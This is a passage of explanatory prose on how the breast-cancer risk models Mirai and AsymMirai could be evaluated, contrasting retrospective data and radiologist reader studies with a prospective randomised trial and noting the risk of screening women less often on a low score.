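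Retrospective data also can't show how doctors would use a score. Mirai ranks patients better than AsymMirai, but a radiologist who ignores AsymMirai's score when its window lies over an implant might do better than one who follows Mirai. She might also dismiss correct warnings. Having radiologists read old mammograms with each model could measure both effects, though radiologists may behave differently when no patient is waiting for the result.

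Finding out whether either model improves health would take a prospective trial, which enrols patients before their outcomes are known. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to plan screening with Mirai, with AsymMirai or under current rules, and then count late-stage cancers, unnecessary biopsies and missed cases. The risk of harm is greatest if a low score leads a clinic to screen a woman less often. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* cautions that evidence on fast-growing cancers and on cancers that appear between screenings is still maturing. A longer gap between screenings would give these cancers in particular more time to grow.
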